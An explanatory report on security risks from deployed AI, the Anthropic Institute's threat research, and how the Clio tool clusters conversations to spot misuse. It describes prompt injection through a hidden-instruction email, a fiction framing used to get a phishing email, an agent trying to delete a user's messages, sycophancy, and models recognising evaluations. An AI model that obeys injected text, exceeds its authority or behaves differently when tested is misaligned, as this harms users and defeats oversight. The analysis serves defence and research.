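# Security risks from new AI deployments, and how research institutes track them through real-world use

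## What deployment adds to security risk, and who is in a position to see it

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer or a working program. Deployment means making that model available for real work, whether to the public through a chat window, to companies that build products on it, or to the staff of the company that trained it. Deployment creates security risks that a model does not pose during testing. People can use the system to do harm, outsiders can attack it, the system can do things that nobody authorised, and copies of it can reach people whom nobody monitors. Research institutes, some inside AI companies and some public, try to track these risks through real use by studying conversations, banned accounts, break-ins and complaints from people who were harmed.

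The developer is the company that trains a model. Usually it also hosts the model on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet. The deployer builds the model into a product or workflow. One company can be both, but a product often involves more parties than its users suspect. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes software that transcribes medical visits. It involves five separate parties: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the model's developer and the supplier of the records system. The patient has no direct relationship with the transcription company.

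### What changes when a model leaves the laboratory

A small team tests a model for specific problems before release, but many more people use it afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI alone was handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. If one in a million of those queries served an attack, there would be over 2,000 such queries a day, scattered among requests that look much like them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such a setting an "open-ended domain", meaning one with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot foresee and test them all.

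Deployment also connects the model to tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. An AI agent is a model with tools attached, so it can carry out many steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. In Rescorla's account, a program called the agent wrapper stands between the user and the model. It sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools with their descriptions. If the task needs a tool, the model replies with structured text that names it. The wrapper runs the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats the exchange until the model produces an ordinary answer. The user may not see the steps in between. Adding tools makes an agent more powerful without changing the model, so a developer may have tested a model that writes text while a customer runs the same model with a mailbox, a payment system and a command line.

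The code and tools around a model are its scaffolding, and the model's developer may not have written any of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that increasingly sophisticated scaffolding, including open-source packages such as OpenClaw, draws more capability out of the models inside it. Scaffolding also affects safety, so a safety result for the bare model may not hold for the product. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gathers earlier experiments on this effect. Yin and colleagues ran 750 tasks and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 51 to 73% of the scenarios that gave an opportunity for it. These percentages do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, since the researchers picked situations likely to expose a weakness. Scaffolding can also make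 a system safer. Rosser and Foerster searched automatically for safer arrangements of several agents and reported a 79.4% improvement.

### Four categories of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the provider's rules. For example, a user can get a working phishing email by asking for a scene in a novel in which a persuasive man emails Alice about concert tickets. Misuse is hard to identify because much of what these systems do is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A company's security tester and someone attacking its network may ask for the same script. Risk depends on uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with the AI system than without it. A criminal gains very little if a chatbot gives him what he could have found with a search engine in ten minutes.

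Attackers can also target the system itself, the data it holds or the access keys it uses for other services. For example, an email with hidden instructions can cause an assistant that summarises it to send the user's mail to a stranger. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text. Stolen keys are an older problem that agents make worse, since a thief who has an agent's keys can do whatever the agent could.

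An agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. For example, an agent that a Meta employee was using tried to delete all her messages. Rescorla regards this as the same fault that makes a chatbot give a bad answer, except that the faulty text goes to a tool, which acts on it.

Finally, capabilities spread through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run out of the developer's sight. Once a developer has released such a model, it cannot take it back. Capabilities can also spread through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of collecting over 3 million exchanges with Anthropic's models for this purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, estimates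 that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models of the day, with the gap varying by capability.

The categories overlap. A prompt injection ends with a system doing something its user never allowed, and a thief with a stolen key then misuses whatever it gives access to. The categories are still worth separating because a remedy for one may not work against another. Banning an account stops misuse from that account, but it doesn't help against prompt injection, where the account holder is the victim, and it isn't possible when someone runs a model on their own computer.

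### What a test before release can measure

Evaluations before release measure what a model can do under test. Benchmarks score it on fixed sets of tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without the AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Monitoring users after release could not replace this testing, because novices would already have the model.

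But the tests have well-known weaknesses. As Casper and Mindermann point out, they can only establish a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some of them. Results also depend on which tools and scaffolding the testers attach, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw a Claude 4.6 model do this so much that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

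Better tests might fix some of this, but they would still have a more basic limitation, because no test of a model shows who will use it, for what, and with what result. Even if an evaluation proved that a model can find flaws in a certain kind of software, the effect on security would depend on whether the software's owners or attackers found the flaws first, and on how quickly the owners fixed them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and that unintended uses appear only after release.

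There is some direct evidence of a gap between models' benchmark scores and how safely they behave. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Both studies concern reliability, and neither involved an attacker. The gap is unlikely to be smaller when someone is actively looking for what the testers missed.

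Usage monitoring, the analysis of how people use a deployed system, can supply some of the missing facts, but it starts only when the harm can start too. People can evade it by spreading their work over several accounts or disguising their requests, and its filters may hinder honest researchers who probe a system for flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available information into data on how others integrate and use a model, data from the applications built on it, and data on incidents and their effects. Different organisations hold these data, and what each can learn depends a good deal on its role.

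### One intrusion from four viewpoints

Suppose a software firm sells an IT-support agent to small medical clinics. A large AI developer hosts the model behind it. The firm wrote the scaffolding and gave the agent a login on each clinic's network. An attacker steals a technician's password for the agent. On a Sunday night, he tells the agent he is checking backups and has it list one clinic's servers, try some old passwords, and copy the patient database to a server he rents abroad. Afterwards, he writes an extortion letter with an open-weight model on his own laptop.

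The developer sees accounts and conversations. The attacker's requests reach it under the software firm's account, mixed in with those of every other clinic. Because the wrapper returns tool results to the model, the list of servers and the address abroad pass through the developer's machines along with the attacker's own words. But checking backups on a Sunday night is normal, and the developer can't tell from the text whether the man asking is the technician. A classifier, an automated filter that labels suspicious requests, might flag the password attempts, but it might also flag many honest technicians. The developer does see requests from many customers, so if the same odd sequence turns up under three unrelated ones, it may be the only party able to notice.

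Developers have published findings from this position for some years. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published an early report on state-linked users whom OpenAI had banned, and such reports are now regular. Bengio and colleagues consider them one reason that accounts of AI-assisted cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed. But the developer chooses what to include, and outsiders can seldom compare a report with the conversations behind it.

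The software firm, as deployer, can see actions inside its own systems. Its logs record the login, the time, the tools the agent used, and the volume and destination of the data. The firm also knows things that don't appear in any conversation, such as that this technician never works on Sundays and that the clinic's backups go somewhere else. Of the four parties, it has the best chance of stopping the copying partway through, by cutting off the agent's login, but only if it keeps such logs and a person or an automated alert is monitoring them on a Sunday night. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes practices for collecting data at this level as inconsistent and rarely standardised.

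When the letter with forty patients' names in it arrives on Thursday, the clinic can confirm at once that the records are genuine. Its firewall has also kept the foreign address, which is a good indicator of compromise, a technical trace that other defenders can use to recognise the same intruder. But the clinic probably cannot tell that an AI agent did the work, because from inside its network the intrusion looks like a routine visit from the support firm. If the clinic reports the theft, it may not mention AI, and a count of AI-related incidents that relies on such reports will be too low.

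Victims' reports are still worth collecting. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing channel through which anyone who deals with a deployed system can report a problem, so that evaluators can look for patterns as reports accumulate. The paper argues for building such channels but does not test one. Casper and Mindermann cite a result from outside security that gives the argument some support. Talk of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT discussion forum nearly six months before journalists broke the story.

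The government sees reports and intelligence. The clinic's report may reach it days or weeks after the theft. By then the government may have two more reports, from clinics in other regions, that contain the same foreign address, and an intelligence service may already know who rents the server. So the government has the best chance of identifying the attacker, but it usually learns of the attack last. It gets the conversations only if the developer hands them over, voluntarily or because a law requires it. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have now committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office, though in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge what difference the code would make.

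When an attacker uses a model running on his own laptop to write an extortion letter, nobody else sees him do it, and no company keeps a record.

The foreign address, however, passed through the developer's machines and was recorded in the software firm's logs, the clinic's firewall and, eventually, a government file. Someone able to search all four could have connected the three clinics early, perhaps before the letters went out. In practice no one can, because the conversations are private, the logs are commercially sensitive, and a firm whose agent has stolen from its customers has little desire to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues list fragmented information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers among the main difficulties in managing these risks.

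Outsiders see even less when a developer uses a model internally. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight. The developer is then also the deployer, and everyone else depends on it to report any problems, at least until the damage reaches someone else's network.

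## The Anthropic Institute's programme on threats and resilience

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a research unit called the Anthropic Institute to publish some of the information that only an AI developer has. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates the announcement to 11 March and describes the institute as a business unit of the company. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, leads it under the new title of Head of Public Benefit. It had about 30 people at launch, drawn from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of the models' capabilities, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effect on jobs. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also named three recruits,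 none of whom joined to work on security: Matt Botvinick, who leads work on AI and the rule of law, and the economists Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* reports that the US government had suspended the use of Anthropic's tools in its institutions, and that Anthropic was at the time suing the government over being designated a supply chain risk. The dispute could hinder the Institute's work, because many warnings about new threats are of little use unless a government receives them and trusts the sender.

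On 7 May, Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, which it expects to revise as evidence comes in. Its four parts cover the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and the use of AI in research and development. The part on threats starts from the observation that useful and dangerous capabilities develop together. A model that gets better at biology also gets better at designing biological weapons, and a model that programs well can break into computers. Anthropic wants to know which threats will grow as a result, so that society can build resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from attacks) before those threats arrive. It also wants to develop early warning systems for threats nobody has thought of yet.

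### The questions, and the data that would answer them

Anthropic begins with dual-use technology. Tools that improve health and education can also serve surveillance and repression, and Anthropic asks whether "observability tools" could be built to show whether this is happening. Such a tool would need records of use and some knowledge of the user, since a wedding photographer and a police force looking for protesters may both ask for help matching faces. In August 2026, Anthropic released the results of three outside studies of Claude conversations. Some of the categories in these studies consisted of people seeking help with prohibited activities. These categories show that such requests exist and how common they are in the sample, but not who made them or what came of them.

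The question about pricing risk mostly concerns insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics against data theft, and in an ordinary year ten of them suffer a theft that costs $200,000. The insurer has to charge each clinic $2,000 to cover the losses. If AI doubles the number of thefts, it needs to charge $4,000, but it learns this only after a year of claims has left it $2 million short. To adjust the price sooner, it would need to know how much thefts increase when malicious requests to AI systems increase. That requires matching a developer's records with insurers' claims, and Anthropic does not propose a dataset for this in the agenda. The Frontier Red Team has put a dollar figure on one threat. According to the team's blog, in December 2025 it tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. On contracts that real attackers had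 exploited after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found flaws worth a combined $4.6 million. An insurer would still need to know how likely someone is to use an agent this way.

Anthropic also asks whether AI will structurally favour the attacker in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. For cybersecurity, the ideal data would show when each software flaw became public, when somebody first had a working attack, and when each owner installed the repair. Researchers could then compare flaws where AI played a part with flaws where it did not. In June 2026 the Frontier Red Team published a study of the attacker's side, which measured how much language models speed up the writing of attacks on N-days, flaws that are already public but that only some owners have repaired. The team has also used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for flaws,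 and then tested whether Claude could write attacks on the flaws it found. A search like this helps whoever runs it first, so its results don't show which side benefits more. The repair dates are in the records of thousands of organisations. Biology has no equivalent of a repair date. Anthropic raises the same question about military command systems, for which armed forces hold the relevant records.

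Anthropic writes that AI capabilities can advance in months while regulation, insurance and infrastructure respond over years, and it asks whether automated repair and AI-assisted detection can close the gap. To answer this, it would be useful to measure how long repairs take with and without these tools, and how often an automated repair breaks something else. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, from January 2026, covers an earlier stage, in which defenders can simulate attacks to find weak points. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to reproduce cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they could have otherwise. The experiment did not shorten the repair itself, in which engineers have to replace a vulnerable controller while the plant keeps the water running.

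The main question about surveillance is whether AI makes it cheaper, more effective, or both. To answer this, it would help to compare the cost of watching each person, and the rate at which an agency flags the wrong people, before and after the agency adopts AI. Agencies have these numbers but rarely publish them. A developer might notice a customer building a surveillance system on its hosted model, but a government can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A developer's usage data would therefore tend to understate the problem, especially for governments with the most to hide.

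Anthropic's remaining question is what the equivalent of the Cold War hotline between the American president and the Kremlin would be for a crisis involving AI. The line might connect two governments, a company and a government, or two companies. It is easy to imagine two companies needing one now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's platform. In an interview reproduced in WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark cited the arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can find ways to talk. Conversations with Claude contain almost nothing relevant to this question. It would be more informative to run an exercise in which several companies and officials respond to a fictional emergency, and to record who calls whom, how long it takes, and whether the person who answers has the authority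 to act. Anthropic proposes an exercise of this kind elsewhere in the agenda, for a sudden acceleration in AI research.

### Who does the work

Anthropic expects many of these questions to guide the Frontier Red Team, which specialises in testing what models can do. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton says the team's mission is to find out whether models have critical, advanced capabilities, and he advertises jobs in autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Nearly every post on the team's blog between June 2025 and June 2026 describes a test or an experiment. For example, the team entered Claude in cybersecurity competitions designed for humans, where it often placed in the top 25% but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

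These tests can give warning on their own. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) described "early warning" signs in dual-use capabilities. Models were approaching undergraduate skill in cybersecurity, and sometimes exceeding it, although Anthropic judged that they did not yet pose a substantially higher risk to national security. When the company announced the Institute a year later, it said its models could discover severe vulnerabilities.

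The Societal Impacts team builds tools for observing how people use AI. Its main tool, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to a person. Under the agenda, the team will also build tools for large surveys and software to observe Anthropic's platform better. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements.

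Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates actual attackers. It works with the company's Safeguards team and is separate from the three teams that formed the Institute. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out the team's work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The steps are easiest to follow using the clinic attack from the previous section.

1. Detect. A security company that exchanges information with Anthropic reports the foreign server to which the attacker copied the patient database. Leads can also come from Anthropic's own detection tools, its enforcement staff and public sources.
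2. Investigate. The team finds the account through which requests mentioning that server arrived, and works out what the attacker was doing and how.
3. Attribute. If the evidence allows, the team identifies the person or group responsible. Often the most it could say is that the same person was behind several accounts.
4. Disrupt. The team bans the accounts involved. In this example the account belongs to the software firm, so a ban would also cut off every honest clinic, and the team would have to work with the firm instead.
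5. Strengthen. The findings go into classifiers, policies and product safeguards, so that the same sequence of requests is more likely to raise an alarm next time.
6. Share. When Anthropic considers it relevant, the team tells governments, other threat investigators or the public.

A ban ends the attacker's access only to Claude. The attacker can open an account with another developer the same day, so the last step matters more than its position suggests.

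Because of this division of labour, the researchers who are supposed to answer the questions about threats mostly produce evidence about capabilities, while the investigators with the best evidence about attackers work elsewhere in the company. The groups do share some information. For example, when Societal Impacts finds violations of the company's rules through Anthropic Insights, it passes the aggregate results to Safeguards. These results show that a kind of misuse exists but do not identify accounts, so Safeguards has to use other tools to find the people responsible.

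Anthropic says the Institute will shape the company's decisions, and gives two examples. The company might publish data it would otherwise have kept, as it does with its Economic Index of how people use Claude at work. Or it might release a model differently, as when analyses of cyber threats contributed to Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing software before attackers can exploit it. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and helped to develop the agenda. The trustees could press the company to act on a finding that its managers would rather ignore. But the agenda does not specify any finding that would oblige the company to delay a release or publish a warning, so the Institute's influence will depend on Clark and the people who listen to him.

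### The argument for monitoring

Anthropic's publications contain the parts of an argument that a developer should monitor how people use its models. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Tests before release measure what a model can do, and leave open what people will do with it.
2. The ways people use a model change after its release.
3. The developer holds the records of that use.
4. A warning based on those records gives defenders time to act.
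5. So the developer should monitor use and pass on what it finds.

The claim about tests is the strongest. When it introduced Clio, Anthropic pointed out that evaluations and red-teaming rely on knowing in advance what to look for. Clark similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that an AI company does not know everything its new system can do, unlike a carmaker, which knows how fast its new car goes. This also supports the claim that use changes, because users keep finding new capabilities after release.

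The developer holds only some of the records, as the clinic example showed. That is enough for the argument, because they include useful records that others lack.

The weakest premise is that a warning gives defenders time. By the time misuse shows up in conversations, an attacker has already started. The developer then has to notice the pattern, investigate it and decide what to publish, and the defender has to read the report and act on it. There is good evidence that this last step often fails. Anthropic says in its summary of the N-day study that a large fraction of the real harm in cybersecurity comes from flaws that are already public. Owners of the affected systems had a warning that named the exact product and flaw, and many of them had not installed the patch. A report that criminals are using AI to write better phishing emails is much vaguer, and there is little reason to expect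 the same owners to respond to it faster.

Tests may also give an earlier warning than monitoring. In March 2025, the Frontier Red Team described the growth in Claude's cyber skills without waiting for anyone to misuse them. Monitoring is better at showing which of a model's capabilities attackers actually use, and a defender with a small budget needs to know this to decide what to fix first.

This changes what good monitoring looks like, though it doesn't defeat the argument. If defenders have little time, a same-day message to the owner of a targeted network is far more useful than a polished report three months later. The best measure of an early warning system would be how many defenders acted on a warning before the attack reached them, which can't be judged well from the number of reports published. Clark argued in his September interview that the "warning shots" of 2026 have opened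 a window in which to act. Whether anyone does so depends mostly on people outside Anthropic.

### A company that studies its own product

Anthropic pays for the Institute, employs its staff and sells the product they study. A finding that Claude had helped many criminals could drive away customers and invite regulation, so the company has a reason to publish findings that make it look careful and hold back the rest. It might also gain from exaggerating risks, since warnings about dangerous capabilities can suggest to buyers that its product is powerful. According to The Decoder, Clark said he has "no concerns" about research funding. That may well be true, but a generous budget does not remove these incentives.

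In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that outside researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told her. For example, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two AI companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content, although anyone who has looked at a public collection of conversations would expect to find some. The omission may reflect how the companies chose their categories or a wish to avoid embarrassment, but readers cannot tell which. If a security report left out a kind of attack, readers would be equally unable to tell why.

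Clark has conceded the central point. "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying," he said in September 2026.

Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that outsiders working alone do not have the data. Researchers can use public collections of conversations, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* points out that these lean towards casual use. They are also small. The AI Observatory, a public platform built by Reuel and her colleagues, combines seven such collections and holds 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users between 2023 and 2025. If one conversation in a million served an attack, the chance of finding even one there would be about 2.5%. The problem is made worse by the fact that people in these collections agreed to share what they wrote, which someone planning a crime would probably refuse to do. WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations,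 came from a free chatbot whose users had to consent twice to publication.

The reply is right that somebody with access to the company's records has to do the work, but it doesn't follow that the company alone should decide what to study and what to publish.

AI companies' large published studies of use offer little help in checking whether a threat reported by one company also appears at others, because they are mainly about work and everyday tasks. Examples include OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, and a Google study of 15 million conversations from July 2026, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *What Google's new AI study tells us*. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the methods of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. All three sorted conversations with the help of O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations, but Anthropic grouped them by specific task,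 while Microsoft and OpenAI used broader types of activity and reported them at different levels. These differences make it hard to compare even how often people use AI for ordinary work such as accounting, so companies are a long way from comparing how often people use it for extortion.

Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which sounds similar to the Anthropic Institute, on 16 September, according to Curi (2026) in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. Shane Legg, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, leads it as Managing Editor, together with James Manyika of Google and DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis. As Legg's title suggests, it differs from the Anthropic Institute in being a forum where Google's researchers and outsiders publish on the social effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Its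 first publications covered economic policy, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing. It also covers the assessment of biological and cyber risks, according to Kommersant's *Google DeepMind запустила институт для исследования общего ИИ*. Neither account mentions a team that studies Google's own records of use. The Anthropic Institute is worth having because it studies Anthropic's records of use, but this also creates the conflict of interest.

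### Letting outsiders in

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic ran its Insights tool to answer them and gave the researchers the resulting categories and percentages. By contract, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules, so the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

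This gave outsiders more freedom than before, and the Stanford group used it to contradict earlier research, which had suggested that people mostly kept consequential tasks for themselves. The group found that people delegated such tasks in over half of the conversations. For security, though, the arrangement has large gaps. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the sample left out customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who builds products on Claude through its programming interface, so it would not have included the support agent in the clinic example. Anthropic also withheld categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, because publishing them might teach others to do the same. This is a sensible precaution, but a researcher studying attacks would want those categories most.

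The withheld or altered categories made up 4.28% of the conversations in Stanford's data, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's, and Anthropic gave the researchers its reasons each time. The published descriptions of what it removed differ slightly. The Stanford researchers write in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, so a reader of the paper alone could conclude that Anthropic had removed the misuse. Anthropic says it passed on most of the evidence of misuse and withheld only the methods of evasion. The paper appeared in November, about six months after the conversations took place. Nobody intended it as an early warning, but the delay matters to anyone hoping that outside studies will catch new threats.

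None of the three groups studied security. Oxford examined how people feel when they use Claude, and METR examined how much time it saves programmers. Anthropic chose the groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. It also paid for the analysis, and its Societal Impacts team had the final say on which data to share. These arrangements are reasonable for a pilot, but a sceptic will want to see what happens when a group Anthropic does not know asks how often Claude helps with break-ins.

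The other remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to that of employees. The six evaluators have company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and can publish assessments of risks and incidents without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only material in a few categories, and METR may say publicly that Anthropic has removed too much. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

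Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because a large bank gets whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them. Unlike bank examiners, whom a bank must accept, METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation.

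METR also lacks access to the evidence that matters most for tracking misuse. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists customer data among the few things the six evaluators cannot see. If that includes customers' conversations, METR can question the investigators who wrote a threat report, read their internal documents and examine the safeguards they changed afterwards, but it cannot check the report against what the attacker typed.

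## Clio: studying conversations in aggregate without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compares Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations to Google Trends, which shows what people search for but not who searched. Similar tools already existed for other kinds of text, but Clio was the first to cover a major AI assistant's traffic in depth. Google researchers have since built on the method.

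Clio groups conversations by similarity, and a person then looks through the groups. This might reveal a harm that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a classifier looks for the kinds of misuse its designers had in mind.

### From conversations to clusters

Suppose Anthropic analyses 100,000 conversations, and these five invented ones are among them:

- Priya pastes in her CV, including her address and phone number, and asks Claude to adapt it for a nursing job at a hospital in Leeds.
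- An account asks for forty search keywords to promote a page about cheap garden sheds.
- Another account asks, in quite different words, for phrases that would bring shed buyers to a website.
- Tom asks why his program for listing the devices on his office network keeps crashing.
- A man asks how to run a town's water pumps past their pressure limit without setting off an alarm.

Clio starts from a random sample. Analysts can narrow it by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns US politics.

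Next, a small, cheap model reads each conversation and extracts its attributes, which Anthropic calls facets. Some are simple, such as the language. The most useful is a summary of the request in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. Priya's conversation becomes "The user asked for help adapting a CV for a nursing job", which omits her phone number and the hospital. Anthropic also instructs the model to be specific about harmful requests, so the summary of the last conversation still mentions the pumps and the alarm.

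Another model turns each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map with 768 dimensions. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions, so the two shed requests are very close together despite their different wording.

Clio then groups the positions using k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres on the map, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With 100,000 conversations and a k of 1,000, the average cluster has 100 members. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because knowing them would help people running many accounts work out how much they could do before their conversations formed a separate cluster.

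K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. The request about water pumps has no close neighbours, so it might be grouped with 400 questions about industrial equipment.

A larger model then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, and writes a short description and a name of up to ten words. The shed requests might become "Generate search keywords for garden shed websites". The pump request has only a one in eight chance of being among the 50 summaries drawn from its cluster. Even if it is, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. The resulting name, "Troubleshoot industrial equipment", doesn't mention the man or the pumps.

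Clio groups the cluster names into a hierarchy in much the same way, so an analyst can start at "digital marketing" and work down to sheds. It also drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. If the pump request had formed its own cluster, Clio would have dropped it at this step instead. Finally, a model checks each description for private details and removes any cluster that fails.

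Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price a company can afford to repeat it often.

### How accurate the clusters are

To test the whole pipeline, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio formed its small clusters unaided, then assigned each to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of invented conversations about 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material and partly to overlap between topics.

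For security, the 84% matters more, though it probably still overstates Clio's performance. The test supplied the list of topics, which an analyst looking for an unforeseen harm would not have. The researchers also ran Clio without a list and thought most of the resulting clusters sensible, but did not quantify this.

Reviewers also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations that covered several topics, where the summary left out some requests. The model usually kept the most harmful request, which limits the risk that someone could hide a harmful request among harmless ones.

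Researchers compared Clio with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers on 500,000 conversations. A model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

The disagreements were more useful than the agreement. The classifiers raised false alarms over CVs like Priya's, network programming like Tom's, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated the model's score as the truth in this comparison. That score tracked human judgement well in the 200 reviewed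 conversations (rank correlation 0.84), but some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may be the model's.

### What clustering finds

The shed requests are based on a real case. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time could not detect the network. Clio showed a large cluster of requests for keywords on the same topic from many different accounts. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Clio also led staff to a group of accounts using one elaborate prompt for explicit role-play, and to people reselling access to Claude. A simple search for matching text could have missed some of these operations.

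There is less evidence that Clio finds harms nobody had listed. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer and ran Clio on a large sample of the new conversations. Staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues do not name an unexpected harm. Before the US election that year, most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules already banned. The best example of an unexpected finding is the missed translations, which revealed a gap in the classifiers, but their content was of a familiar kind.

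Cluster names also need careful reading. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that its naming instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, and that Claude tends to exaggerate. Claude can label ordinary help with a legal question "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. If a cluster called "Probe company networks for weaknesses" doubles in size between March and April, attackers may have become busier, or Claude may have phrased its summaries a little differently. An analyst can use a cluster as a lead, but needs another method to establish a trend. Anthropic advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories for counting.

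### The privacy objection

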